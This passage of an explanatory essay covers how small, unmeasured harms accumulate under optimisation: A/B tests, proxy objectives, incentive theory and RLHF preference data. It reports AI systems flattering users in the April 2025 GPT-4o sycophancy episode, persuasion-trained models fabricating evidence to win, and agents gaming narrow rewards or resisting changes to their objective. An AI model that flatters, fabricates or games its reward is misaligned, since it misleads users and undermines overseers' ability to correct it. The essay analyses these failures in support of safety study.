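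But a poor experiment is more likely to find no evidence of harm. If the music service included a quarter as many users in its experiment, the standard error would double, and the chance of detecting the 0.2 percent loss would fall from about 20 percent to 8 percent.

### Fifty launches and a thousand genres

If the service launches 50 changes that each cut listening by 0.2 percent, it loses about 9.5 percent of its original listening time (1 − 0.998⁵⁰), although each loss is well below the 0.5 percent floor. The tests would stop some harmful changes, so the service would have to try about 62 of them to launch 50.

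The last of the 50 tests would look no more alarming than the first, because its control group uses the product as it stands after 49 launches and the comparison shows only the latest 0.2 percent. Spotify's *What are Longitudinal Guardrails?* describes the same problem with app speed. If 50 launches each add 5 milliseconds, the total delay is 250 milliseconds. The article calls this a real operational concern at a company that launches thousands of experiments a year.

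A single launch can also spread small losses across many values. Suppose the new home screen reduces listening to each of 1,000 minor genres by half a standard error. A test on one genre would detect the loss only about 7 percent of the time. If the screen had no effect, 1,000 such tests would still produce about 25 false alarms of harm, so a careful analyst would use a stricter threshold. Dividing the 5 percent error rate among the 1,000 tests puts the threshold at about 4.1 standard errors, and the analyst would then most likely flag no genres.

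Adding the estimates gives a very different result. The losses total 500 times the standard error of a single estimate. If the errors in the estimates are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard error of the total is only √1,000, or about 32, times that of a single estimate. The total is therefore nearly 16 of its own standard errors from zero, which leaves practically no doubt that the screen did harm. In general, if each of n losses is k standard errors, their total is k × √n of its own standard errors from zero.

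Independence is a strong assumption here, because the same users supply all the data. If one group happens to contain keener listeners, many genres will look better at once. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the errors for any two genres raises the standard error of the total to about 318, which puts the loss only 1.6 standard errors from zero.

A plain total would also miss a mixture of gains and losses. If 500 genres gained half a standard error and 500 lost as much, the effects would sum to zero. The analyst could instead divide each estimate by its standard error and average the squares. That average would be about 1 if there were no real effects and about 1.25 with these effects. Across 1,000 independent estimates, the difference is 5.6 times the typical chance variation in the average. The analyst could then conclude that the screen had effects, but not which genres gained or lost.

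### Genetic variants and human height

Geneticists faced a similar problem with height. Family resemblance suggests that genes account for about 80 percent of the variation in height within a population. By 2010, studies of tens of thousands of people had found about 50 genetic variants with a statistically significant link to height, which together explained only about 5 percent of the variation.

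Yang, Benyamin and colleagues (2010), in *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of heritability for human height*, analyzed 294,831 variants together instead of testing them one at a time. They took 3,925 people who were at most distant cousins and measured how similar each pair was across the variants. They estimated that this similarity accounted for 45 percent of the variation in height, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. If this estimate is right, significance tests had missed about 40 of the 45 points because the individual effects were too small.

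The method could not identify which variants mattered. The researchers thought that much of the gap between 45 and 80 percent came from variants that their measurements tracked poorly. *Methodological Considerations in Estimation of Phenotype Heritability Using Genome-Wide SNP Data* reports a similar figure, 44.7 percent, for 14,419 African American adults, but warns that undetected family relationships could bias such estimates.

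Many of the missing variants later reached significance in larger samples. Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, combined 281 studies covering 5.4 million people and found 12,111 significant variants. In people outside those studies, these variants explained about 40 percent of the variation in height among those of European ancestry and 10 to 20 percent among others. About three-quarters of the participants had European ancestry, and the measured variants are often poorer markers of the causal ones in other populations.

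Among people of European ancestry, the number of discoveries rose steadily with the size of the study:

| People studied | Significant variants |
|---|---|
| 130,010 | 240 |
| 241,724 | 633 |
| 695,648 | 2,794 |
| 1,632,839 | 4,867 |
| 2,502,262 | 7,020 |
| 4,080,687 | 9,863 |

A rule that kept only the significant results of the first study would have treated the effects of most variants in the last row as zero. Those variants already affected height, and the larger studies found them because they could detect smaller effects.

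### When thresholds work and when shrinkage does better

Geneticists have a good reason to use a strict significance threshold. Yengo and colleagues tested about 1.4 million variants. At the 5 percent level, about 69,000 of them would have looked significant even if none affected height. At the level they used, 5 in 100 million, they could expect fewer than one false alarm. A false alarm may lead a laboratory to spend years studying the wrong gene, or a company to abandon a useful feature.

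Thresholds also give accurate estimates when a few effects are large and the rest are zero. Suppose an analyst estimates 1,000 effects, each with a standard error of 1, and judges a method by the sum of its squared errors. A threshold keeps estimates more than 4 standard errors from zero and sets the others to zero. The alternative, shrinkage, moves every estimate towards zero by the same fraction, chosen here to minimize the total squared error.

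| Method | Ten effects of 10, the rest zero | 500 effects of +0.5 and 500 of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every estimate | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Keep only estimates beyond 4 | about 11 | about 250 |
| Shrink every estimate | 500 | 200 |

In the first case, the threshold removes nearly all the noise and keeps the ten real effects, while shrinkage cuts the estimates of those effects in half. In the second case, the threshold discards almost everything. Shrinkage keeps a fifth of each estimate, which is a better guess of the true effect than zero or the whole estimate.

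The advantage is larger when the effects share a direction, provided the analyst shrinks them towards their average instead of zero. A standard version, the James–Stein estimator, replaces each estimate mₖ with

m̄ + (1 − ξ) × (mₖ − m̄)

where m̄ is the average of all K estimates. The amount of shrinkage, ξ, is the squared standard error times (K − 3), divided by the sum of the squared differences between the estimates and their average, and it cannot exceed 1. If the estimates differ from each other no more than chance would predict, ξ is close to 1 and they all move almost to the average.

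For each of the 1,000 genres that lost half a standard error, the formula would therefore record a loss of about 0.5. When all the estimates are equally precise, shrinking them towards their average leaves their sum unchanged, so the recorded losses would still total 500. Shrinking them towards zero by the fraction in the table would leave a total of only 100, and the strict threshold would leave almost nothing.

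In *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments*, Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon (2019) tried shrinkage on 17 Facebook experiments that each compared between 3 and 72 versions of a message, such as an invitation to start a charity fundraiser. They treated the original results as the truth and simulated smaller experiments from them. Shrinkage reduced the squared error by about 15 percent on average and did not increase the total squared error for any experiment. It made the estimates for some extreme versions less accurate, and they warn that simple shrinkage performs poorly when most effects are near zero and a few are large.

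Including small effects also improves predictions of height. In one group of people with African ancestry, the 453 genetic variants that were significant in that population predicted 8.5 percent of the variation in height. A method that jointly estimated the effects of about 1.1 million variants predicted 15.4 percent.

Shrinkage can guide the decision to launch as well. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, propose that Netflix, where they did the work, should launch a change whenever its expected effect is positive. Let d be the estimate, s its standard error, μ the average true effect of similar ideas, and τ the standard deviation of those true effects. If the true effects follow a bell curve, then

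expected effect = (τ² × d + s² × μ) / (τ² + s²)

Suppose similar ideas have lowered listening by 0.05 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percent. If a test of the new home screen shows a gain of 0.2 percent with a standard error of 0.18 percent, the expected gain after combining the result with that history is about 0.09 percent. Under this rule the company would launch the screen, although a 5 percent significance test would require an estimated gain of at least 0.35 percent.

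Sudijono and colleagues prove that rules of this kind are equivalent to significance tests with a different cutoff, so a company could adopt one without replacing its software. For the Netflix programmes they studied, the best cutoff was much looser than 5 percent, assuming that launching a change has no drawbacks of its own. That assumption is false in practice. Kellogg Insight (2025) describes a mathematical model in which each successful change makes a product more complex and the next improvement harder to find.

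The company needs some cutoff to decide on a launch because it has to either launch the screen or not. But it can record the screen's effect without one, entering even an expected gain of 0.09 percent, or an equally small loss, and adding it to the effects of other launches.

### Guardrails, margins and holdout groups

A change that improves one thing may harm another, so companies also track guardrail metrics, which measure things they don't want to damage. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) gives the example of a Spotify experiment intended to increase music listening. The team uses podcast listening as the guardrail and also watches for a rise in the share of users whose app crashes. Schultzberg reports that guardrails lead to rollbacks in 42 percent of Spotify's experiments.

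InfoQ (2021) describes three checks at Airbnb. One flags any metric that falls by more than a set percentage. Another requires the standard error to be small compared with that percentage, which stops a team from passing with a tiny experiment. A third flags any statistically significant fall, however small, in especially sensitive metrics such as revenue.

Spotify's more demanding rule uses a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss a team is willing to accept. With a margin of 1 percent, the team launches a change only if every value in the confidence interval is better than a 1 percent loss. An imprecise experiment tends to fail under this rule, and the team has to discuss openly how much of one thing it would give up for another.

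But the margin applies to each launch separately, so the losses can add up. In the experiment with 627,200 users per group, a change that cuts listening by 0.2 percent would pass this test more than 99 percent of the time, so nearly all of the 50 harmful changes would pass. To guarantee a combined loss of no more than about 1 percent, the service would need a margin of 0.02 percent per change. Even a harmless change would then need about 392 million users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of passing.

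Medical researchers call the same problem bio-creep. If drug B is only slightly worse than drug A, and drug C only slightly worse than drug B, a series of trials could eventually lead to the approval of a drug that barely works. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated such series in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* and found that bio-creep was rare unless the older drug's effect changed from one trial to the next. So repeatedly allowing small losses doesn't always lead to decline, which also depends on how good the new drugs tend to be. To reduce the risk in migraine treatment, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margin partly on the older drug's original placebo trials, so that small losses aren't measured only against the latest drug.

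Software companies can keep a similar fixed reference by tracking the metric itself over months, or by adding up the estimated effects of all launches, including effects that were not statistically significant. In an example from Spotify, 40 launches that each appear to add 2 milliseconds to loading time would together prompt an investigation into an apparent 80-millisecond slowdown.

The total can still be too low if a company adds up only the changes it launched. In the example of the 50 harmful launches, the service had already rejected the versions with the worst estimates. The remaining estimates would average a loss of about 0.14 percent instead of the true 0.2 percent, so they would add up to about 7 percent instead of 10 percent.

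Gains, by contrast, tend to be overestimated, because teams tend to launch changes whose estimates were high by luck. Statsig's *Cumulative impact versus big wins* reports that the measured combined effect is almost always smaller than the sum of the individual estimates, and often much smaller.

A holdout group avoids both errors. Spotify describes its version in *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* The company keeps new features from a small share of users, typically 1 to 5 percent, for weeks or months, then compares those users with everyone else. This measures the combined effect of the launches, including any ways they strengthen or cancel each other. According to GrowthBook, product teams at Facebook and X used six-month holdouts of 5 percent of traffic or less.

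A small holdout would be enough to detect the combined harm from the 50 harmful launches. If the music service withheld every change from 10,000 users and compared them with millions of others, the standard error would be about 1 percent and the smallest reliably detectable loss about 2.8 percent, well below the combined loss of 9.5 percent. Reliably detecting a single 0.2 percent loss takes nearly 8 million users across the two groups.

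The holdout would not show which launches did the harm. It also denies some users real improvements, and it becomes less accurate if a team forgets to exclude those users from a launch or if friends who have the new features influence them. For these reasons, companies usually end a holdout after some months and start another, whose baseline already includes the earlier losses. If listening fell by 1 percent every six months, a 10,000-person holdout would usually fail to detect each drop, and after ten years listening would be down 18 percent.

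### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI relied partly on A/B tests when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

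The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, of the model's memory and of more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are noisy, as are the preference comparisons that developers use in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

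OpenAI's standard evaluations of the combined model generally looked good before release, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI decided that the users' positive response outweighed the testers' unease, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

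The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues had described the same general problem in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, that a short-term change in a metric may not predict the long-term effect.

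The episode differs from the 50 launches in that OpenAI published no effect sizes, so nobody outside the company can tell whether each change caused a little sycophancy or whether it appeared mainly when the changes were combined. A larger A/B test would not have helped, because it would only have made OpenAI surer that users liked the update. The lack of a sycophancy measure was an admission cutoff, and the testers' vague reports were the best available evidence of what the other tests left out.

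OpenAI responded by changing its launch rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even if the A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect or based on testers' judgment. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try certain models before release. It said it would announce even subtle updates, because it had concluded that no launch is really small.

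Giving testers' impressions more weight will also cause some false alarms. Suppose 20 testers each independently have a 5 percent chance of feeling uneasy about a harmless model. At least one will object to 64 percent of harmless models, so letting any single tester block a launch would stop most of them. Four or more testers will object to fewer than 2 percent of harmless models. Several vague complaints can therefore be strong evidence even when none is convincing alone, but only if someone counts them together.

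## What an optimiser does with values missing from its objective

OpenAI's launch tests for GPT-4o did not measure sycophancy, but some human testers still noticed that something was off. An optimiser ranks options only by its objective, so it has no other way to detect a problem that the objective misses. It also examines far more options than a person would, which makes a missing value more harmful.

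Suppose a town has 100 possible timetables for its main square and scores them on markets and concerts, but not quiet. The five top-scoring timetables have no quiet hours. A committee that looks at three timetables chosen at random has about a 14 percent chance of seeing one of those five, and its members might reject it because they live nearby. A program that scores all 100 will always choose one of the five.

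This kind of search also pushes the dropped effects in one direction. The committee's choices may add or remove quiet hours, so some of its errors cancel, but the program removes quiet hours whenever it can use them for something that raises its score.

### Twelve hours in a town square

Suppose the square has 12 hours a day to divide between markets, concerts and quiet. Each use is worth the square root of its hours, so one hour is worth 1, four hours are worth 2, and every extra hour adds less than the one before. An AI agent can change the timetable, but its objective counts only markets and concerts. It starts from the first row of this table and works down:

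| Markets | Concerts | Quiet | Agent's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.46 | 5.91 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The first two hours that the agent takes from quiet raise the true value slightly, because markets and concerts had too little time. After that, the score keeps rising while the true value falls. Converting the last hour of quiet adds 0.21 to the score and lowers the true value by 0.79. Someone who checked only the agent's early changes would conclude that it was doing a good job.

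### The theorem and its conditions

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete objective leads to this kind of decline. Their model describes the world by L attributes, and people want more of each. The utility function U(s) gives the true value of a state s, and the constraint C(s) ≤ 0 determines which states are possible. Both U and C rise with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up part of a shared limit. In the square, C is the total number of hours minus 12. Each attribute also has a lower bound, here zero hours.

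The designer gives the agent a proxy, a substitute objective that depends on only J of the L attributes. The agent then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lower bound. To see why, suppose the agent had stopped with some quiet left. It could then have raised the proxy by replacing a few minutes of quiet with concert time, so the proxy was not yet at its maximum. The argument works however much people value quiet and whatever search method the agent uses.

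The main theorem is that, under two conditions, optimising the proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level. One condition is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The other, called compactness, is roughly that any sufficiently large change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can ensure compactness. If benefits and costs both add up across attributes, and each attribute costs at least some minimum amount per unit, it is enough that each attribute's benefit per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

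Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the objective. True utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5 units, for a total of 20. Maximising the first two raises them to about 7.1 each and leaves nothing for the others, for a total of about 14.1. In the simulation, utility rises, levels off and then drops. Every other choice of two attributes also eventually leads to a loss.

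The guarantee of unlimited harm depends on the omitted value having no lower bound nearby. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that a lower bound can prevent such harm. Quiet can't fall below zero hours, so the square settles at 4.90. Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can plainly do harm in those cases too.

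Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted value is above its minimum today and that every possible state with that value at its minimum is worse than the present. The square meets this condition, because it starts at 5.91 and no timetable without quiet is worth more than 4.90. If it had started with 11 quiet hours and half an hour each of markets and concerts, its value would have been 4.73, and switching to the best timetable without quiet would have been an improvement. An incomplete objective is therefore most dangerous where things are already fairly well balanced.

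Both versions of the argument describe the end result of optimisation, not how soon the decline begins, so an agent that stops early may do only good.

### Omitted values that survive

Diminishing returns make each extra hour of markets or concerts worth less, and the last hours of quiet worth more. If every hour of quiet were instead worth a constant 0.2, the best timetable would have no quiet, and leaving quiet out of the objective would not reduce the true value. At the other extreme, if every halving of the remaining quiet did the same amount of harm, the true value would fall without limit as quiet approached zero.

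A correlation between the omitted value and a counted one gives less protection than it seems to. Towns with good markets may also have quiet squares because well-run towns provide both, but an agent that replaces quiet hours with market hours breaks the correlation. Neth shows that the first theorem still applies when the objective counts only something that usually accompanies what people want.

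A causal link protects the value better. If tired residents bought less, losing quiet would reduce trade, so the agent would preserve enough quiet to sustain trade, which might be much less than the residents need.

Designers could also give quiet a small weight in the objective. How much this helps depends on the form of the objective. The next table compares an agent that scores the square root of the hours, as before, with one that scores the plain number of hours:

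| Weight on quiet | Quiet hours left, square-root score | True value, square-root score | Quiet hours left, plain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.90 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 5.13 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 5.77 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 5.99 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 4.5 | 5.99 | 12 |

With the square-root score and a weight of only 0.1, the agent keeps less than four minutes of quiet, which recovers about a fifth of the lost value. With the plain score, which is linear, even a weight of 0.9 makes no difference, because every hour the agent moves from quiet to markets gains 1 and loses 0.9, from the first hour to the last. Above a weight of 1, the agent gives all 12 hours to quiet and none to the other two values.

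Small weights can still matter in a linear objective when one decision affects many values at once. In the example of the 60 minor values, an optimiser whose objective gave those values half their proper weight would count only half of the 1.2-unit loss, score the proposal at 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and approve it. It would reject the proposal only if the weights were more than five-sixths of their proper size.

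Fixed weights can also become wrong when circumstances change. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, considers an objective that adds total well-being to average well-being at a fixed exchange rate. Suppose the rate is chosen so that the two count equally for 8 billion people. If new technology allowed a population of 80 billion, the total would count ten times as much as the average, and the average might no longer have a meaningful effect on decisions. Eckersley prefers an objective that includes uncertainty, such as 70 percent confidence that one outcome is better than another. A system with this objective could ask for human supervision in doubtful cases, though Eckersley doesn't consider this or any other way of handling them ideal.

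A small weight on the wrong thing can do great damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent should pass through an intermediate state to reach a goal with a reward of M. The objective is correct except that it also gives a reward of M/20 for each step spent in the intermediate state. The agent receives M once when it reaches the goal, then waits a very long time before the cycle restarts. If a cycle takes 100 steps, reaching the goal averages M/100 per step, while staying in the intermediate state averages M/20. The best policy under this objective is therefore to stay there and never reach the goal.

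### Holding values steady or changing the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to forbid the agent from changing any attribute that its objective omits. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. In the square, the agent would have to keep 6 hours of quiet, and since it already divides the other 6 hours in the best way, it would do nothing. The town would avoid the fall to 4.90 but miss the rise to 6.00. The rule is also hard to implement, because the agent has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed. Penalties for side effects are an attempt to approximate the rule.

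The second remedy is to let people update the objective as the world changes. This guarantees nothing if the agent might waste resources, because it could destroy a large amount of an omitted value for a tiny gain before anyone reacted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning it reduces an omitted value only as much as its gains require.

The objective should then contain the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility from spending a little more of the shared resource on them. At the start, utility rises at a rate of about 0.29 per extra hour for markets or concerts and 0.20 for quiet, so the objective should contain markets and concerts. When each use has 4 hours, all three rates are 0.25, and the town must stop the agent or change its objective. The method works as long as people check often enough to keep up with the agent's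 changes and the agent doesn't prevent them from changing its objective.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome. At each stage the objective contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent leaves everything else unchanged. In the square, the agent could first divide 9 hours equally between markets and quiet, with concerts still at 3. Concerts would then be the most sensitive attribute, so the agent would balance them against quiet, leaving markets at 4.5 hours and the other two at 3.75 each. Further rounds would bring all three towards 4 hours.

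Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and know its sensitivity. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. A less demanding method is to optimise the best available proxy and stop when things seem to be getting worse. That still requires someone to notice the decline and identify its cause, and the harm may take time to appear. In the square, a survey that could detect only falls of at least 5 percent from the peak would miss the decline until about one hour of quiet was left.

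### Paying for what can be measured

Economists reached a similar result about employees three decades earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills the tests measured and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication, so they preferred a fixed wage.

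Both effects appear in the model. Suppose that the tests measure basic skills perfectly and do not measure higher-order thinking at all. The best bonus per unit of measured effort is then

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

where B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking skills. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ comes from the teacher's personal cost of effort. It is the amount of effort that thinking skills lose for each unit the bonus adds to basic skills. If both kinds of effort are worth 10 per unit and the ratio is 0.8, the best bonus is 10 − 0.8 × 10 = 2, although basic skills are worth five times as much. If thinking skills are worth 15, the best bonus is −2. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, the ratio is negative and the bonus should be larger than 10. When test scores are noisy and teachers dislike risk, the best bonus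 is closer to zero.

Paying no bonus can be best when part of a job can't be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful and gives good advice. They assume that the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, can switch effort freely between the two parts of the job, and produces nothing of value if he neglects the unmeasured part. With any bonus for speed, the builder then puts all his effort into speed, and the job is worthless. On a fixed wage, he is willing to divide his effort as the owner asks.

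Weak incentives work here because many people do some unmeasured work without extra pay. An AI agent will do so only if its earlier training or its instructions have given it that tendency. Strong optimisation of a narrow score may gradually weaken that tendency, which is a reason to optimise less. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the theory to AI agents and describes the structure of their performance metrics as uniquely transparent. This gives AI designers an advantage over employers, because the designers can inspect what a score leaves out before they train an agent on it.

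Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another person the rest. The town could similarly let an agent optimise the layout of the market stalls, where few important effects go unmeasured, and have the council decide how many hours the market gets.

### How fragile is value?

A town square without quiet is worse than before but still worth something. Yudkowsky, who wrote the dust-speck example, argued in *Value is Fragile* that leaving out certain values would make the whole future worthless. He imagined a mind with nearly every human value but no dislike of boredom, which would replay one ideal experience forever. Another mind might value the feelings of discovery and friendship but not real discoveries or friends. A third might make real discoveries without any conscious experience of them, though Yudkowsky was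 unsure whether that was possible. In such cases, he wrote, "A single blow and all value shatters". He added that not every omission would be this destructive.

This is a stronger claim than the theorem about omitted attributes. In the square, the values add together, so losing one leaves the others intact. Yudkowsky's examples are closer to multiplication, where one zero makes the whole product zero. Novelty and consciousness may well work this way, since they affect how much every other experience is worth, but quiet and privacy probably do not. Whether an omission ruins everything therefore depends more on which value is missing than on how many are.

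The outcome also depends on how hard the system optimises. An agent that stopped at 90 percent of the highest possible score for the square would leave about 2.3 hours of quiet, and the true value would be 5.92, slightly above where it started. Pursuing the last tenth of the score removes the remaining quiet and lowers the true value to 4.90.

The usual illustration of fragile value is an AI system that turns the universe into paperclips. That goal is very different from human values with one part missing, and even mild optimisation for it produces little that people value. By contrast, a system with slightly wrong ideas of honesty and helpfulness would act much like one with the right ideas in most ordinary situations. The two would differ most on extreme options that only a powerful search would find.

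Advanced systems might not search that hard. A system could get nearly everything it values from modest resources, or follow rules against certain acts regardless of the result. Having many systems with different objectives is a less reliable safeguard. If none of those objectives includes quiet, dividing the square among the systems may still leave no quiet. Neth sees two particular reasons to worry about AI. The first is that developers already train many systems under heavy optimisation pressure, which will probably grow with computing power. The second is that a flawed objective does more harm in a system that people use all over the world.

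### Models trained to persuade

Researchers have recently trained language models on objectives that left out honesty. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought. El and Zou instructed the models to be truthful, but only the audience's preferences determined which messages won.

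Another model then checked the results for five kinds of harmful content. The rate of such content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained models. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. The trained model won about 57.5 percent of contests against the original on that task. The two exceptions were in Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.8 percent to 6.6 percent with one training method and 5.5 percent with the other.

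Some of the other changes are too small to mean much individually. After the second kind of training, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.91 to 1.27 percent. On 1,024 test products that is roughly four extra pitches, which chance could explain. The gain in sales was also close to zero, so the model was hardly trading honesty for success. Most comparisons changed in the same direction, which is better evidence, although they share models and baselines and so are not independent.

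Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a larger effect with stronger optimisation. They used records of 1,221 historical criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London, each with a fixed list of evidence. A model playing the prosecutor had three turns to convince another model, playing a juror, that the defendant was guilty. The reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. They trained on 1,121 trials and kept 100 for testing.

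Training raised the average shift with a stubborn juror, who started at a 10 percent probability of conviction, from 0.49 to 0.86 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also invented more claims in two settings they weren't trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. As training went on, they became worse at recognising their own inventions as false, so some of the increase was probably error rather than deliberate deception.

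The models also had honest methods available. Logical arguments, like invented evidence, were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, and the reward did not distinguish between the two. Honesty and persuasion did not have to be traded off within a fixed total, unlike the hours in the square. The models fabricated more because the reward did not penalise it.

Wei and colleagues then tried to restore the missing value, honesty. Training the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. The researchers got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable methods, a few honest examples and a reward penalty for misconduct.

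Designers cannot list every value in advance, so they also need agents that can infer what a request leaves out. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks with unstated requirements in areas such as privacy, accessibility and catastrophic risk. The agents could have discovered these requirements by exploring their surroundings, but the best model passed only 48.3 percent of the tasks.

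*EComAgentBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in shopping agents. Average accuracy across seven models was 51.8 percent when a request had at most one implicit requirement and 27.2 percent when it had three or more. Adding explicit requirements had no comparable effect. These agents seem to have had more trouble working out what shoppers wanted than satisfying many demands, though stronger models have appeared since both tests.

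## Where AI training discards small differences in value

Developers usually build a chatbot by training a language model to predict text, then adjusting it towards answers that people prefer. The standard method for the second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from their choices how to score answers, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. A small preference can lose most or all of its influence in this process, even if nobody intended this.

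Suppose a user wants help with a letter to a landlord and mentions an illness in passing. Two drafts are equally good, except that one leaves out the illness. Most people would slightly prefer the discreet draft, by perhaps 0.05 on the reward model's scale. Training may weaken or discard this preference in several ways. Researchers have measured some of these effects, but others have only been calculated and may be smaller in practice.

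### Twelve thousand comparisons for one preference

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which relates the difference between two rewards to the chance that a rater picks one answer over the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An answer that is 3 units better wins about 95 percent of comparisons, while one that is 0.05 units better wins 51.25 percent. A developer needs about 12,500 comparisons to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing 51.25 percent from an even split at the usual 5 percent significance level. For a 90 percent chance, a formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives about 16,800.

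The comparisons don't all have to involve the same letter, because a reward model can learn about discretion from any pair in which only one answer is discreet. If one pair in 20 is like that, a set needs 250,000 pairs to include 12,500 useful ones. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a set of about that size, with 245,898 pairs.

With less data, the estimated value becomes less certain but doesn't drop to zero. In the simplest case, a reward model trained on 1,000 useful comparisons would estimate the value of discretion with a typical error of about 0.06. About one time in five, it would score the indiscreet draft higher.

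The Bradley-Terry model has no cutoff of its own below which it ignores differences. It works like stochastic rounding, since each vote is all or nothing but the votes are right on average. The votes preserve the size of a preference because human raters are inconsistent. If raters noticed every difference and always chose the better answer, that answer would win 100 percent of the time whether the gap was 0.05 or 3.

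### Discarded ties and narrow margins

Developers often apply a cutoff when they choose which comparisons to train on. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes the developers of Meta's Llama 3, who chose to "discard samples with similar responses". The developers of Qwen2 kept only the best and worst of several answers to each request. The Apertus pairs also match a best answer with a worst one, and 97.9 percent of them are at least two points apart on a scale from 1 to 5. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) keeps a pair only if one answer is safer than the other by a minimum margin.

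These filters have a sound engineering reason. Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. When the two answers are nearly the same, this training can make both less likely. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 pairs from each of three levels of difficulty, and its performance fell as the margins narrowed. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also found that training on narrow-margin pairs gave poor results, though none of its selections of pairs made the model worse than it was before DPO. Sometimes a narrow margin means that there is little to learn. *MINT* (2026) drops conversation turns where the candidate answers hardly differ, which are typically greetings and plain factual exchanges.

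A filter can remove a lot of data. Pang and colleagues found that about half of the pairs in two popular datasets differed by less than one point. Any such filter would remove the two letters to the landlord, which differ only in discretion.

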